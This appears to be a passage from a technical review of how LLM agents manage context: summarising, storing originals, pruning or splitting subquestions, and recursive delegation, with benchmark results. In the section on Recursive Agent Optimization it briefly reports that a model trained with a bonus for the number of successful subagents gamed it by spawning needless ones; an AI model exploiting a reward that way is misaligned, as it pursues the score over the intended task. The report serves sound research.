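With GPT-5, the recursive model's lead over compaction ranges from 4 points on CodeQA to almost 58 on OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to how much of the text each task requires. A BrowseComp-Plus question depends on a few of the 1,000 documents, so a summary can leave out the rest. OOLONG requires nearly every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires nearly every pair of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, and a summary that drops one entry loses 999 pairs.

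This is a good reason to expect compaction to fail on OOLONG-Pairs, but the score of 0.1 does not show that it did. The lists fit easily in GPT-5's window, so an agent that summarises only when its context is full probably never had to. GPT-5 also scored 0.1 without compaction. More likely, GPT-5 could not compare all the pairs and write out the long list of matches in one pass. The recursive model could do much of this with code, and scored 43.9 even when it could not make sub-calls.

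The OOLONG lists also fit in the context window, which may be why compaction changed GPT-5's score by only 2 points. BrowseComp-Plus and many of the CodeQA texts do not fit, and compaction helped a great deal on both benchmarks.

The 20.8-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus is a fairer measure of what compaction loses, but the summariser was weak. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model than GPT-5, for the summaries and GPT-5 only for the final answer. If GPT-5-nano left out the document needed to answer the question, GPT-5 could not recover it. The recursive model made its sub-calls to GPT-5 mini, which is larger than GPT-5-nano.

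Zhang and colleagues do not mention a smaller summariser for Qwen3-Coder, so its results are a partial check on whether the weak summariser explains GPT-5's gap. Qwen3-Coder's gap on BrowseComp-Plus was 6.7 points at depth one but 30 points at depth two. The weak summariser may therefore explain some of GPT-5's gap, but probably not all of it.

### Keeping the originals

One way to address these problems is for a program to save the full text that a summary replaces, so that the agent can look things up. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records a long series of coin tosses. If it relies on fixed-size summaries, it will eventually be unable to report a particular toss, but it could still find the result in a saved history.

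LCM, the memory system by Ehrlich and Blackman, is built around such a store, a database that holds every message unchanged. The context holds recent messages in full and summaries of older ones. As it fills up again, LCM can combine several summaries into a broader one. LCM starts summarising in the background when the context reaches one token limit, and makes the agent wait only if the context reaches a second, higher limit.

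The program, not the model, attaches an identifier to each summary, so the link to the original text survives however many times LCM summarises. The agent can search the saved messages for a word or pattern, or have a summary expanded into the original messages. Only subagents can expand summaries, because the recovered text might otherwise fill the main context. The main agent therefore receives a subagent's report of the original messages, and that report could also omit something.

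Although the store is lossless, Ehrlich and Blackman say they cannot guarantee that the agent will recover what it needs. They also point out that searching a saved conversation for exact text works only if the agent already knows which words to look for. Their summaries are meant to help by showing roughly what each part of the history contains. But if the summary of the birthplace branch does not mention a battle, nothing in it suggests that the branch holds the date. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) makes the general point that with unlimited storage, the difficulty is finding the right text again.

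An agent is most likely to search for a detail when it can tell that the detail is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 and then answered questions about 20 of them. It got 8 right and said that the other 12 facts were no longer available. With a store like LCM's, it could have searched for those 12.

In the running example, the agent gets no such warning. It finds January 8, 1815, which looks like a complete answer, so it has no reason to reopen the birthplace branch. It also has no reason to reopen a branch if the summary has turned a guess into a fact. A program could reduce this risk by automatically searching the store whenever the agent opens a new subquestion. A search for "Battle of New Orleans" would bring back the article with the earlier date, and the agent could compare the two dates.

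There is little direct evidence that storing the original steps behind a summary improves results. HiAgent can retrieve these steps, and its success rate fell by 10 points when Hu and colleagues removed this ability. But it fell by 30 points when they removed the written summaries, and by only 20 when they removed both, so the individual figures are not very reliable.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model, LCM averaged 74.8 on OOLONG and Claude Code averaged 70.3. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute most of that lead to LCM's use of separate model calls for the list entries, which keeps the list out of the main context. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can recover a detail that its summaries have dropped.

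## Deciding when to split, stop or prune

A summary shortens a branch only after the agent has done the work. The agent can reduce the work by not opening a branch or by abandoning one midway. It can also discard the result of a finished branch.

| Decision | Work saved | What the agent has to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not opening a branch | All of it | The subquestion and earlier findings | The agent skips "Which other albums has Stanton Moore made?" |
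| Abandoning a branch midway | Whatever remains | Partial findings | The agent follows another album called *III*, then drops it because its performer's home town has no battle |
| Discarding a result | Almost none | A finished answer | The agent compiles a list of Moore's albums but leaves it out of the synthesis |

The earlier an agent decides, the more computation it can save, but the less information it has to decide with. Strictly, pruning means abandoning a branch or never opening it. Many papers also use the word for discarding a result, which can improve the final answer but saves little computation because most of the work is already done.

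### How Hi-Q decides

Hi-Q, the system by Kim and colleagues, finds out whether a question needs splitting by first trying to answer it. It handles each node as follows:

1. The model fills in any names it has already found, such as Stanton Moore.
2. The program retrieves five passages, and the model tries to answer from them. If it can, work on the node stops there.
3. If it can't, and the node is not yet at the depth limit of 4, the model looks for a way to split the question in two. One subquestion must supply a fact that the other needs. If there is no such split, the branch ends without an answer.
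4. A separate check asks whether answering the two subquestions in order would recover the parent's full meaning. The model can repair a faulty pair once. If the pair still fails, the branch ends.
5. Hi-Q works through the prerequisite, splitting it further if necessary, and then the question that depends on it.
6. The model combines the results into an answer to the parent question.

If the prerequisite fails, Hi-Q still tries the dependent question, using the passages it has collected so far. A search for Moore's birthplace might fail to establish it but still return a passage that mentions New Orleans, which could be enough to find the battle.

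Hi-Q tries to answer a question before splitting it, so how complex the question looks does not decide whether it gets split. The question about *III* has three hops, but it would not need splitting if the first five passages covered the album, its performer, the birthplace and the battle.

### A rule for splitting

Kim and colleagues derive a rule for this decision from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a node is unresolved, meaning that the retrieved passages don't support an answer. Let *D*_R be the cost of splitting a node that was already resolved, and *D*_U the cost of stopping at one that was not. Both costs include everything that follows from the mistake, such as extra model calls, the risk of drift and a wrong final answer. The right decision costs nothing extra, so the expected costs are

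splitting: (1 − *p*) × *D*_R

stopping: *p* × *D*_U.

Splitting is at least as good as stopping when (1 − *p*)*D*_R ≤ *pD*_U. Adding *pD*_R to both sides gives *D*_R ≤ *p*(*D*_R + *D*_U), so the agent should split when

*p* ≥ *D*_R / (*D*_R + *D*_U).

Suppose a needless split carries a loss of 2 and stopping too early carries a loss of 8. The agent should then split when the probability that the node is unresolved exceeds 2/10, or 20%. If that probability is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for splitting and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for stopping, so the agent should split even though the node is probably resolved. If a needless split would launch a long research project and carry a loss of 12, the threshold rises to 12/20, or 60%, and the agent should stop.

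The results for Hi-Q give a rough estimate of the real threshold. Splitting every node lowered exact match by 3.4 points, and never splitting lowered it by 9.7. Hi-Q split about 35% of questions on average across the three benchmarks. If those were the questions that needed it, the 3.4-point loss came from the other 65%, so a needless split lowers exact match by about 5.2 points per question. The same method gives a loss of about 27.9 points for stopping too early, which puts the threshold at about a 16% chance that a question needs splitting. This estimate mixes two samples of questions, assumes that Hi-Q made the right decisions, and ignores the cost of model calls.

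The rule looks at one node at a time. Kim and colleagues do not claim that following it everywhere produces the best possible tree.

### How well the simple test works

Hi-Q splits a question if the model fails to answer it from the passages and stops if the model succeeds, without calculating *p*. Kim and colleagues checked 100 MuSiQue cases in which the model had failed to answer, and judged that it should have been able to answer in only 10. In 66 cases the question was too broad for the search to find the evidence, 10 had badly formed subquestions, and 14 came from defects in the benchmark. The model made only one mistake on the 50 altered, unanswerable questions, but it wrongly declined to answer 11 of 100 answerable ones.

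The low error rate on altered questions probably understates how often Hi-Q stops too early. Hi-Q left 54.8% of MuSiQue questions unsplit, but its exact-match score on the whole set was only 45.0%. Even if every matching answer came from an unsplit question, at least 18% of the unsplit questions did not get a matching answer. Some of those answers may have been right but worded differently, and splitting would not have fixed all the others. Still, 18% is above the rule's threshold of about 16%, which suggests that Hi-Q should split more often.

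Kim and colleagues tested this. They tried both stopping and splitting at 3,060 decision points from 817 questions, and trained a small classifier to predict which would turn out better. They then used the classifier to decide whether to split the original question. With a threshold chosen for accuracy alone, the average number of model calls rose from 7.6 to 10.4, while exact match changed by −0.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +1.5). With a threshold chosen for both accuracy and compute, the average was 8.6 calls and exact match changed by −1.4 points (−3.2 to +0.4). Neither version improved on the simple test, so the experiment gives no sign that Hi-Q would gain from splitting more at the root.

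A classifier that uses only the question does not help much either. Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system, predicts from the wording whether a question needs no search, one search or several. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it chose several searches for 959 and scored 26.4% exact match, compared with 27.3% for always using several. A benefit would be hard to show on MuSiQue, since every question has at least two hops. But a classifier also cannot predict from the wording whether a particular search will return all the evidence.

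### What each part of Hi-Q contributes

The table shows exact match (%) when Kim and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. The last two rows use a sample of 100 questions per benchmark because splitting every node was too expensive to run on the full set.

| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.3 | 45.0 | 64.5 | 57.9 |
| Splits once, in advance | 58.0 | 39.0 | 57.6 | 51.5 |
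| Ignores dependencies | 62.5 | 34.2 | 44.5 | 47.1 |
| Full system, small sample | 62.0 | 49.0 | 71.0 | 60.7 |
| Splits every node, small sample | 58.0 | 45.0 | 69.0 | 57.3 |

Ignoring dependencies caused the largest loss, averaging 10.8 points. The loss was 20 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 1.8 on HotpotQA, where Hi-Q split 10.7% of questions, so the order of subquestions seldom mattered. Splitting every node lowered the score by 3.4 points, or 10 of the 300 questions, a difference small enough that chance may explain part of it.

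The check led to a repair in 14.8% of splits on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18.8% on HotpotQA. Removing it lowered F1 on MuSiQue by only 0.7 points. If each repair affected a different question, the check changed the subquestions for about 6.7% of questions, so most repairs probably made no difference to the final answer.

The next table compares resource use per question, averaged over the three benchmarks. The last column applies GPT-4o mini's August 2026 prices to the token counts. The cheaper version of Hi-Q uses shorter reasoning and a depth limit of one.

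| Method | Exact match (%) | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Q | 57.9 | 5.7 | 12,343 | 558 | 13.5 | $2.19 |
| Hi-Q, cheaper version | 54.6 | 2.9 | 4,641 | 131 | 4.8 | $0.77 |
| IRCoT | 44.2 | 2.9 | 43,701 | 74 | 6.4 | $6.60 |
| Least-to-most | 40.7 | 5.4 | 6,874 | 424 | 11.0 | $1.29 |
| Self-Ask | 35.7 | 6.4 | 4,591 | 98 | 8.0 | $0.75 |
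| PropRAG | 52.3 | 1 | 1,411 | 88 | 23.1 | $0.26 |

Hi-Q takes twice as long as IRCoT but costs a third as much, mainly because IRCoT puts far more text into each call. PropRAG looks cheapest because its figure leaves out the cost of building its network of statements, which Kim and colleagues put at more than $2,500 for the full HotpotQA collection of 5.2 million passages. The cheaper version of Hi-Q is a good choice unless an extra 3.3 points of exact match are worth nearly three times the price.

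### Too many subquestions or too few

The method in *From Query to Logic* scored higher with one extra subquestion than with exactly as many subquestions as facts to find, and it scored lower with one too few. The paper concludes that a redundant step often helps.

The extra subquestion may not have been redundant. The method returns the answer to its last subquestion as the final answer, so deciding which of two people is older takes one subquestion for each birth date and a third to compare them. Only the two dates count as required facts. Comparison questions would therefore often appear to have one subquestion too many, and they also tend to be easier than chains. The method's F1 on chain-like questions was 0.476, almost the same as the 0.479 it scored with the "right" number of subquestions. This would explain the pattern even if redundant steps do not help, but the paper does not break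 down the results in a way that could confirm it.

*Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (Linders and Tomczak, 2025) describes a system in which a small language model answered questions from a database of films. The model needlessly split about 16% of the one-hop questions in a sample the researchers examined. The system did slightly worse than a version that never split on one-hop questions, but better on those with two or three hops. This fits the assumption that a needless split usually does less harm than a missing one.

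Splitting can also fail when nearly all the subquestions are good. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) had models translate 100 questions about US road bridges into SQL, a database query language. The models either wrote the query directly, split the questions that seemed to need several steps, or split by default. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

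| Model | Direct | Selective splitting | Splitting by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 80 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82 | 79 | 73 |

Human reviewers checked 258 of the subquestions and judged 96.9% of them valid. Errors often arose later, when a model combined the partial queries. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's national rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. Each part of the work was reasonable, but the combined query picked the 15 states first and then ranked them only against one another, so it did not give their national ranks.

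Splitting also took longer. With GPT-4.1 mini, the average time per question rose from 6.1 seconds to 12.8 with selective splitting and 20.3 with splitting by default. The tests were too small to rule out modest gains or losses in accuracy. For GPT-4.1 mini with splitting by default, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from −7.5 to +5.5 points.

These results are consistent with those for Hi-Q. In multi-hop search, splitting mainly helps the model find missing evidence, but here the model had the database from the start. The selective version also decided whether to split a question by how complex it looked, not by whether a direct attempt had failed. With GPT-4.1 mini, splitting by default corrected 5 of the direct method's 14 wrong answers but gave wrong answers to 6 of the 86 questions it had got right. A perfect rule for choosing between the two methods would have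 scored 91%. But a wrong SQL query usually still returns a table, so the program can't detect failure as clearly as when a model finds no answer in a set of passages.

### Stopping when the model is confident

Some systems stop only if the model's answer also passes a test of confidence. Jiao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PruneRAG*, measure confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. For an answer with *n* tokens, the score is

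(*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80 scores 0.92. The system rejects it because the threshold is 0.95. The system then splits the question in two or, if it can't, searches for the names and key phrases in the question. The tree has a maximum depth of 3.

The table shows exact match (%) with the model Qwen3-8B, followed by the average number of searches in brackets.

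| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.6 (2.0) | 17.6 (3.3) | 41.2 (3.4) |
| No confidence test | 53.4 (1.9) | 16.2 (3.2) | 39.6 (3.3) |
| Always splits, no confidence test | 42.0 (5.3) | 15.2 (5.8) | 32.0 (4.6) |

The confidence test rejects answers that the system would otherwise have accepted. This raises exact match by 1.4 to 3.2 points but, despite the system's name, slightly increases the number of searches. Most of the reduction in searching comes from letting a node stop when it has an answer. Removing that option lowered exact match on HotpotQA by a further 11.4 points, whereas Hi-Q lost 4 points there when it split every node. Needless splits may do more harm with a small model, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

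A confidence threshold cannot reject a wrong answer to which the model assigns a very high probability, because the score measures the model's confidence in its wording rather than whether the answer is correct. For example, if every passage the model has read dates the Battle of New Orleans to January 8, 1815, it may assign that date a very high probability even though the question asks when the battle started.

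*D²F-ReAG* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to rate the reasoning behind an answer from 0 to 10, and splits the question if the rating is 7 or lower. The system discards unreliable or irrelevant subanswers and skips any remaining subquestions once the reasoning for the original question scores above 7.

The reported averages for 2WikiMultiHopQA imply that the system answered about 65% of questions without splitting them. Those questions took an average of 9.5 seconds and 2,267 tokens each, while the others took 73.5 seconds and 13,321 tokens. A language model judged 71.0% of the answers to unsplit questions correct, and 65.0% of the answers to split ones. The system split the questions it found harder, so the lower figure does not show that splitting did harm. The 29% error rate on unsplit questions is more worrying, because the system accepted those answers at once.

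An agent can also finish the branches before deciding whether to use them. *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that generates three candidate answers to a parent question: one from its children's answers, one from retrieved passages and one from the model's memory. The system scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its explanation, also accounting for the model's confidence in the split and in the children's answers, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Choosing an answer at random instead lowered F1 by 10.9 to 19.8 points across the three benchmarks.

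Returning to the parent question can also correct for a bad subquestion. In one example, the question was which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in the Modern Drummer Hall of Fame. A version that answered the subquestions in sequence ended with one about who the drummer was, and answered "Neil Peart". The tree version had the same subanswers but returned to the original question and correctly answered "Rush".

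This method does not reduce searching. Cao and colleagues warn that it needs a model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It scored an F1 of 62.6 on HotpotQA with a large GPT-3 model, but 26.4 when Jiao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B. They used a different search system and document collection, so the smaller model may not explain the whole drop.

### Pruning by relevance

Research reports offer more to prune than short factual questions do, because their trees are larger and their branches overlap. Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues (2026), in *Not Worth Another Token*, tested pruning in GPT-Researcher, a program that splits a research question, searches for each part and writes a report. Their main method scores a passage or subquestion *x* as

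*λ* × (similarity of *x* to the original question) − (1 − *λ*) × (greatest similarity of *x* to anything already kept),

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. It favors material that is relevant and new.

Pruning before a search prevents a branch from opening. Pruning after a search stops the branch from growing by removing passages before they prompt further subquestions. Pruning just before writing the report only discards results. The table shows averages for 100 reports. A language model rated overall quality, and the last column measures how well the report covers the main points of reference documents without contradicting them.

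| Where the program prunes | Nodes | Tokens | Minutes | Quality | Main points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pruning | 29.0 | 375,400 | 57 | 57.8 | 70.2 |
| Before the report | 29.0 | 366,000 | 74 | 57.8 | 65.3 |
| After each search | 8.8 | 114,600 | 23 | 56.6 | 63.5 |
| At all three points | 7.8 | 100,100 | 19 | 55.9 | 63.4 |

Pruning after each search cut token use by 69% and lowered the quality rating by only 1.2 points. It also reduced coverage of the main points by 6.7 points, a loss that the quality rating barely reflects. Pruning just before the report saved almost no tokens, because the program had already done the searches.

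The savings also don't show that the method chose the right branches to cut. The full tree has 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 29 nodes, so removing its lowest level would leave 13 without scoring any branches. Kolukuluru and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a smaller search that used the same amount of compute. Such a search might have produced equally good reports.

Pruning by relevance to the original question is risky in a multi-hop chain. In the running example, suppose a review of *III* has a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.4 to the material already kept, while an article on the Battle of New Orleans has similarities of 0.2 and 0.1. With *λ* = 0.5, the review scores 0.15 and the article 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the review and remove the article, which contains the answer. Comparing each passage with the current subquestion would make this mistake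 less likely, because that subquestion names the battle.

### Abandoning a branch midway

An agent that can return to an earlier point in the tree takes less risk when it opens a doubtful branch. *TreeSeeker* (2026) gives each subgoal its own search tree and has the agent choose whether to continue a useful branch, try an uncertain alternative, or prune the branch and go back. The program keeps a short record of each branch's evidence, conflicts and signs of failure. This record lets the agent compare branches and should make it less likely to repeat a failed search.

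*Explore Before Committing* (2026) adds a check before the tree branches. The check gives a model the original question, the latest search result and the number of steps left. The model chooses a single path if the next step is clear, and several branches if the evidence does not safely favor one direction.

If a search turned up two albums called *III*, this check would give the agent a reason to follow both performers. With Stanton Moore and the invented musician from Baltimore, both branches would end in a well-supported date, so the agent would have no good reason to prune either. It should report both dates and say which album each belongs to.

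## Separate contexts and training models to delegate

An agent can give each node its own context instead of summarizing or pruning a transcript that the whole tree shares. This keeps every context short, however deep the tree becomes. The agent then has to decide what information to pass to each node and how much to trust the node's answer, and recent work trains models to do both.

### The stack of frames

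In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, each unfinished node has a frame on a stack. A call adds a frame, a return removes one, and the model reads only the frame on top.

On the running example, the stack changes like this:

| Event | Frames on the stack, active frame last |
|---|---|
| Start | Root |
| Call | Root, performer's birthplace |
| Call | Root, performer's birthplace, performer of *III* |
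| Return "Stanton Moore" | Root, performer's birthplace |
| Call | Root, performer's birthplace, Moore's birthplace |
| Return "New Orleans" | Root, performer's birthplace |
| Return "New Orleans" | Root |
| Call | Root, start of the Battle of New Orleans |
| Return "December 14, 1814" | Root |

The stack holds one path through the tree at a time, so a binary tree of depth 4 never needs more than five frames. The paper calls the length of the longest frame local space and the combined length of all frames on the stack global space. Only local space has to fit in the context window, because the program can store paused frames elsewhere.

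In the basic version, a parent does not keep the subquestions it asks. After the first return, for example, the birthplace frame gains the words "Stanton Moore" without the question they answer. One variant keeps the question next to the answer. Another puts the original question at the front of every child's frame, which should make drift less likely but adds tokens to each one. The paper used both variants to train a model on logic puzzles.

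### What deep recursion can compute

The paper's theorems compare ways of managing context by the hardest problems each can solve when the model can read only about *S* tokens at a time. *S* must be at least as long as the input.

| Method | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| One context that only grows | Every problem that takes a computer about *S* steps, and none that needs more than about *S*² |
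| One context with summaries, or recursion to a fixed depth | Every problem that a computer can solve with memory proportional to *S* |
| Recursion to any depth | Every problem that a computer can solve in 2^(*cS*) steps, where *c* is a constant |

If *S* grows as a polynomial of the input's length, the three rows correspond, in order, to the problems solvable in polynomial time (P), with polynomial memory (PSPACE), and in exponential time (EXPTIME). Computer scientists widely believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, so deep recursion should be able to solve problems that no summarising agent with the same context can.

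A fixed depth adds nothing in theory. If the stack can never hold more than four frames, everything the system remembers fits in 4*S* tokens, and a single context of that size could do the same work. The difference between 4*S* and *S* is only a constant factor, which doesn't matter in the theory. Without a limit on depth, the stack can grow to exponentially many frames, and the paused frames act as memory that a single context does not have.

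Shallow trees can still be worthwhile in practice, since a factor of four may determine whether a model suffers from context rot.

One of the proofs shows how small frames can carry out a very long computation, such as a program that runs for a million steps. To find out what one memory cell holds at the end, a frame asks what a few nearby cells held one step earlier. Each child asks the same about the step before, and so on back to the start. A frame needs only the program's input, the cell's position and the step number, which takes about 20 binary digits for a million steps.

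This saves context but takes an enormous amount of time. The stack can become a million frames deep, and different branches repeat the same questions. A program could save and reuse answers, but the basic recursive model does not. Recursion also cannot shorten the text a single call has to read. If the answer is somewhere in a long document, some frame still has to find and read the right part.

The paper also considers more elaborate systems, in which the program around the model can use tools, combine several models and rewrite its text between calls. It proves that, if the tools and models keep to similar limits, these systems cannot solve a larger class of problems than simple calls and returns with the same local space and depth.

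All of this assumes that every step is correct. The theorems show that some Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could carry out each step exactly, but not that training would produce it or that any current model comes close. By the *p*^*n* formula, a run of a million steps would need an error rate of about one in 10 million steps to succeed 90% of the time.

The paper acknowledges that errors can accumulate but argues that a single long chain of reasoning has the same weakness. It adds that a return deletes the child's working, so mistakes in that working cannot mislead other nodes. This helps if the child recovers from its mistake. Otherwise, the wrong answer still reaches the parent, which can no longer see the working that might have exposed it.

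An experiment on a 4×4 Go board tested the idea by measuring errors that models actually made. Small networks learned to reproduce the search that proves whether the player to move can force a win. On positions like those in training, the recursive version, which used separate contexts, reproduced 91.8% of searches exactly, compared with 73.4% for one growing context and 71.0% for one context with finished reasoning erased. On searches longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5%, 1.0% and 5.6%, in the same order. All three models had the same size, data and amount of training, so this is good evidence for separate contexts. But the recursive model failed to reproduce most of the longer searches, even in a game with exact rules.

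### How a recursive language model works

A frame that starts with a short subquestion is of little use if the prompt itself is too long to read. The recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues built deal with this by keeping the prompt outside the context:

1. The program stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access the rest.
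2. The model writes code that can search the prompt or cut it into pieces. The code can also call a model on any piece, including inside a loop.
3. The program runs the code and keeps the results in variables. It adds the code to the model's history, along with only a short excerpt of whatever the code printed.
4. The model writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it sets a variable called "Final". The program returns the value of that variable as the answer.

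Because the excerpts are short, a run can last many turns. If each turn adds at most 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's context window can hold 136 turns, and each turn can launch thousands of calls.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a similar-looking design in which the agent can also run code and call other models. In that design, the prompt goes straight into the context window, so it can't be longer than the window. The model writes out the final answer itself, so the answer can't exceed its output limit. It also has to write each sub-call individually, even if it needs a thousand of them.

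For the last two hops of the running example, simplified code might look like this:

```
docs = [d for d in context if "Stanton Moore" in d]
city = ask_model("In which city was Stanton Moore born?", docs)
docs = [d for d in context if "Battle of " + city in d]
date = ask_model("When did the Battle of " + city + " start?", docs)
```

The code passes the bridge entity in a variable, so the last question cannot contain an unresolved phrase such as "that city". But the code inserts the value verbatim, so if the first call returns "New Orleans, Louisiana", the next search looks for "Battle of New Orleans, Louisiana" and probably finds nothing.

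### When the model has to find its own split

This method beat compaction in Zhang and colleagues' tests on long texts, but most of those tests are easy to split because the model can divide a list or a set of documents into parts. LongCoT-mini is harder to split because its subproblems depend on one another. The table breaks down GPT-5.2's results (%) by subject and adds a test with hints but no recursion.

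| Set-up | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Model alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, depth 1, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, recursion cut scores in both mathematics and computer science by more than 70%. Hints raised them above the scores of the model alone.

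According to the hints, models that try to "think harder" in the Python session score about 0%, and the root must not do any mathematics itself. Instead, it must use a sub-call to list the subproblems and their dependencies, copying each subproblem word for word. It then sends out every subproblem whose prerequisites are complete, including the earlier answers in each request. Before using an answer, the root must either check that the value is plausible or ask again in different words and check that the two answers agree. These rules guard against drift and error propagation, and the model evidently did not follow them reliably on its own.

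On mathematics, the model scored higher with hints alone (37.0%) than with hints and recursion (32.0%). The hints-only version left out the instructions about sub-calls, so the hints were not identical, but the comparison gives no evidence that recursion itself helped. In the other four subjects, hints without recursion lowered the score, and Zhang and colleagues report that the model became confused when it had to follow the procedure in a single context.

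The 65.6% score therefore measures how well GPT-5.2 can follow a problem-splitting method given in its instructions. On OOLONG, GPT-5 also did better when its instructions included worked examples of splitting, even examples unrelated to the task.

Training could make such instructions unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected runs by Qwen3-Coder. Its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28.3% on their four long-text tests, and its runs became more than three times as fast. They trained only the root's behaviour because they assumed that a sub-call is an ordinary request that needs no special skill. This assumption is reasonable at depth one, but a child that can make its own sub-calls also needs to know how to delegate.

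### Recursive Agent Optimization

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains all levels of the tree together, using a single model for every node, so the model learns both to write subquestions and to answer them. Each agent works in a Python session and can launch copies of itself, one after another or at the same time. The program limits the depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent can take.

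The training method is reinforcement learning. Each node receives

reward = *s* + *λ* × (average *s* of its children),

where *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a node did its own task. The second term is the delegation bonus, and *λ* sets its size. A node without children gets no bonus.

Suppose *λ* is 0.4 and the root of the running example has two children. If the birthplace child succeeds but the battle child returns the wrong date, the root's answer is also wrong, and the root's reward is 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both children and the root succeed, the root's reward is 1.4. The birthplace child gets credit for its own correct answer in either case. If every node received only the root's result, training would discourage the birthplace child's correct answer whenever the battle child failed.

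The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed because a bonus based on the number of successes is easy to exploit. When Gandhi and colleagues tried rewarding the number, the model launched more and more subagents for easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. Rewarding the share prevented this.

The bonus still does not measure whether a subquestion was worth asking. A parent that asked "Which other albums has Stanton Moore made?" would earn the full bonus if the child answered correctly. The term for the node's own success counteracts this, since a parent that asks only irrelevant questions will usually fail at its own task. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus only for models that delegate too little at first, and set *λ* to zero in two of their three main experiments.

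For each task, the system builds eight trees and compares every node's reward with the average reward of the roots in the other seven. Because lower levels contain more nodes, it also weights the nodes so that each level counts equally. In a batch with 8 roots, 32 children and 160 grandchildren, each root gets a weight of 8.3, each child 2.1 and each grandchild 0.4. On a crafting game, the trained model succeeded 89% of the time when each node had its own reward and the levels were weighted this way. Its success rate was 75% without the weighting, 79% when every node received the root's reward, and 61% with both changes.

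### Results on three tests

The table compares recursive agents with single agents trained on the same tasks. TextCraft-Synth is the crafting game. Oolong-Real consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions, and DeepDive consists of multi-hop questions that require web searches. Times and token counts are averaged over tasks where both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, where both scored above zero.

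| Test | Single (%) | Recursive (%) | Single, seconds | Recursive, seconds | Single, tokens | Recursive, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, easy | 97 | 100 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 25,000 | 34,000 |
| TextCraft-Synth, medium | 87 | 98 | 38.1 | 20.9 | 775,000 | 181,000 |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard | 20 | 88 | 180.0 | 73.3 | 8,619,000 | 1,225,000 |
| Oolong-Real | 20.3 | 32.0 | 12.6 | 175.4 | 15,100 | 324,800 |
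| DeepDive | 24 | 40 | 13.3 | 233.0 | 19,900 | 561,400 |

In TextCraft-Synth, the agent has to make an item whose ingredients may themselves need making, through up to nine levels of recipes. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medium tasks only, with recursion limited to six levels. On hard tasks, it used as many as 10 levels and succeeded 88% of the time. It did equally well on hard tasks with a context window of 8,000 tokens, whereas the single agent with that window completed none.

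Giving the single agent more attempts did not close the gap. Gandhi and colleagues gave it 25 tries at each hard task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. It reached 48%, using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent.

This is the best evidence so far that a trained model can use deep recursion well. Wang's models, which did worse at depth two than at depth one, had no such training. But the game removes much of what makes question trees difficult. Each recipe lists the ingredients, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to split the task. A subtask is just a list of items and quantities, so drift is unlikely. Agents also share one inventory, so whatever a child makes is immediately available to the others.

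In nearly all successful runs on Oolong-Real, the root divided the transcript among one layer of children, so the task did not require deep trees. The comparison also put the single agent at a disadvantage. During training, its window held 32,000 tokens, while the transcripts had at least 55,000, so it learned to search for keywords instead of reading. It still did this in the final test, where its window was large enough for the whole transcript.

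DeepDive is the closest of the three to the question about *III*. One of its questions describes a historic state in Southeast Asia, its last ruler and a legend about that ruler, without naming any of them, and asks when a film of the legend came out. The agent has to identify each in turn to reach the answer, 1962. The recursive agent averaged a depth of 2.9 on questions that both agents solved and 4 on questions that only it solved.

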